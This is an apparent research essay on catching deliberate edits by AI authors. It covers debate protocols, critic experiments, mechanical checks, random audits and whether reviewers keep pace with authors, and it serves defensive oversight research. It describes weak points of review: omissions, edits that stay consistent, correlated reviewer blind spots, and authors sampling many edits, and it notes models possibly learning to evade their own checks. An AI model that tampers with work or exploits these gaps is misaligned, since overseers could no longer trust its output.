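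*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for a large pull request. One debater writes the code, and the other looks for flaws and claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first traces through the function to defend it, and the dispute narrows to one step that relies on a software library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now has to check only which version the company runs.

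With the supply agreement, the second debater would quote $500,000 from clause 14 and $5,000,000 from page 52, and the judge would read two sentences instead of 60 pages. Debate can also help with omissions. If the second debater claims that the agreement has no liability cap, the first can refute the claim by quoting one. If it can't, the judge knows that the cap is missing without searching the agreement. Neither debater could prove that someone had deleted "not" from the clause on late delivery, because the proof would require a record of what the parties agreed.

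Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little a judge has to read under ideal conditions. One debater writes down the result of every step in a computation. The other points to a step that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation with s steps, the judge has to read at most

log₂ s + 3

bits of information, or about 23 bits for a million steps. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited ability, so the opponent always finds the wrong step. A real opponent has to notice the edit first, and if it has the same blind spots as other reviewers, the debate will never turn to clause 14. Debate makes an error easier to judge once somebody has found it. It raises recall only if the prospect of winning makes the debaters better at searching.

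### Arguments that nobody can check

A dishonest debater can also defend a false claim by breaking it into parts that are too hard to check. The opponent may know there is a flaw somewhere but be unable to find it. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in early experiments.

Prover-estimator debate is designed to reduce the problem. The prover divides the claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. The estimator can assign low probabilities when a flaw seems likely, even if it can't locate it. If the prover can't show that any of the probabilities is unreasonable, the argument fails.

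However, the method also rejects some correct arguments that depend on very precise probabilities. The claim that a long document contains no harmful edit may be one of them, because it is true only if every clause is sound. Suppose an agreement has 100 independent clauses. If each has a 99.9 percent probability of being sound, the whole agreement has a 90 percent probability of being sound. At 99 percent per clause, that falls to 37 percent. A difference of less than one percentage point per clause changes the agreement from probably sound to probably unsound, so the method might reject many documents that have nothing wrong with them.

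*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) identifies another limitation of prover-estimator debate. The guarantees hold only on average, so they may not cover a document chosen by an adversary. The paper presents a new protocol whose guarantees cover the worst case. Both results are theoretical, and neither shows how trained models would perform in debates about real contracts.

### Experiments with debate

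Experiments on debate have had mixed results. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) found that debate helped judges answer questions about a text they could not see. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that the advantage weakens when the judge can see the text, which suggests that debaters help partly by finding the relevant evidence. This is encouraging for long documents, because a manager with no time to read 60 pages is in much the same position as a judge who can't see the text.

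Elasky and colleagues tested the less favourable case, in which a weaker model judged a stronger model's solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles with the whole problem in view. Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. In those three pairs, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish this as a rule.

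Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique provided most of the benefit with less work. For a long document, this suggests having one model write, another report the worst problem it can find, and a third party check that passage.

Debate may work more reliably when the third party is a person. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries helped human judges but had mixed effects on models. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop was not statistically significant. A company that replaced its human judges with a cheap model to handle more documents could lose the benefit of debate.

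### Mechanical checks and random audits

A program that adds up columns or compares files is not prone to the same errors as language models. It misses an adversarial edit when nobody has written a check for that kind of edit, or when the check skips the altered passage.

Zubeldia and colleagues had Claude count which errors in astrophysics papers each part of Skepthical had found. The specialised modules identified 27 of the 36 numerical errors that Skepthical found, 11 of the 21 citation errors and 7 of the 31 mathematical errors. The general review, where models read the whole paper, found the rest, about half of the total. Claude made the count in a single pass, so the numbers are approximate, but neither kind of review seems able to replace the other.

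Even a narrow check makes tampering harder. If a program confirms that the liability cap is the same everywhere in the supply agreement, an adversary who changes the cap in clause 14 also has to change it on page 52. Somebody could notice that extra edit, or the file's version history could record it.

In a random audit, a person examines a small share of the work thoroughly, and the author can't predict which share. McAleese and colleagues used audits to monitor their own contractors. A more experienced person reviewed a random selection of each contractor's tasks, with a median of 14 percent. If a share a of the documents gets an audit, and an auditor recognises a harmful edit with probability h, the chance of catching at least one of n altered documents is

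1 − (1 − a × h)ⁿ.

With a = 0.14 and h = 0.5, the chance of catching at least one altered document is 7 percent if there is one and 77 percent if there are 20. Audits are therefore unlikely to catch a single edit but likely to catch an author that tampers regularly. They work best if the auditor chooses which documents to check after the author has finished.

Audits also measure how much the AI reviewer misses on real documents, which tests with planted errors can only estimate. But they need large samples when tampering is rare. Even auditors who overlooked nothing would have to check about 3,000 documents and find no edits to be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 had been tampered with.

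What an auditor samples also matters. Someone who reads six random pages of the supply agreement is unlikely to see both clause 14 and page 52, and may see neither. An auditor who picks a few figures at random and traces each one through the whole document and back to the record of the negotiations would find the edit if the cap was among those figures.

### Whether reviewers can keep up with authors

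The case for optimism starts with how quickly reviewers have improved at finding errors in financial documents and real bugs in code.

People also don't need to be as good as the reviewer at finding errors to check its reports. Lovering and colleagues point out that inconsistencies are often hard to find but easy to verify. A lawyer who would never have connected clause 14 with page 52 can confirm a reported conflict between them within a minute, though some reports take longer to check.

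Models, too, may need less computing to review work than to write it, because a reviewer needs to find only one flaw while an author has to get everything right. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs even with a small fraction of the computing the author model had used.

The case for using several reviewers is weaker if they miss the same edits. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were most correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In an extreme case, two better reviewers could provide less protection than two worse ones. If two reviewers each miss 40 percent of the edits independently, 16 percent get past both, but if two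 better reviewers miss the same 20 percent, 20 percent do.

The models that write the work are improving too. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research which found that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise. In OpenAI's code review system, the same underlying model writes and reviews code. The reviewer's recall on known bugs was lower for the model's code than for code written by people, and fell faster on the model's code when the reviewer had less compute. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to evade its own checks. So far, they consider the reviewer about as effective on the model's code as on human code, judging by how often its comments lead to changes.

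An adversary that can try many times has a further advantage. McAleese and colleagues sampled ChatGPT many times to get correct solutions to difficult programming problems, and paired them with incorrect ones. Showing people one critique of each solution did not significantly help them choose the right one. The researchers suspect that far more computing went into the solutions than into the critiques. An adversary could use computing in the same way, by generating many versions of an edit and keeping the one that reads best.

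The optimistic case is stronger for edits that contradict something else in the document, because newer models find more of them and people can check the results. The case is much weaker for omissions and for edits that leave the text consistent, because better reading can't replace comparing the text with the original or with a record of what was agreed.

How well reviewers catch deliberate edits by a capable AI author will depend on whether reviewers improve faster than authors. Researchers could measure this by having several generations of models plant errors under the same rules, then having every generation review all the edited documents. If each generation caught a larger share of its own errors than the previous generation caught of its own, reviewers would be improving faster. If that share stayed flat or fell, rising scores on today's benchmarks would give a false impression of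 progress, because the errors in those benchmarks don't get harder to find as authors improve.
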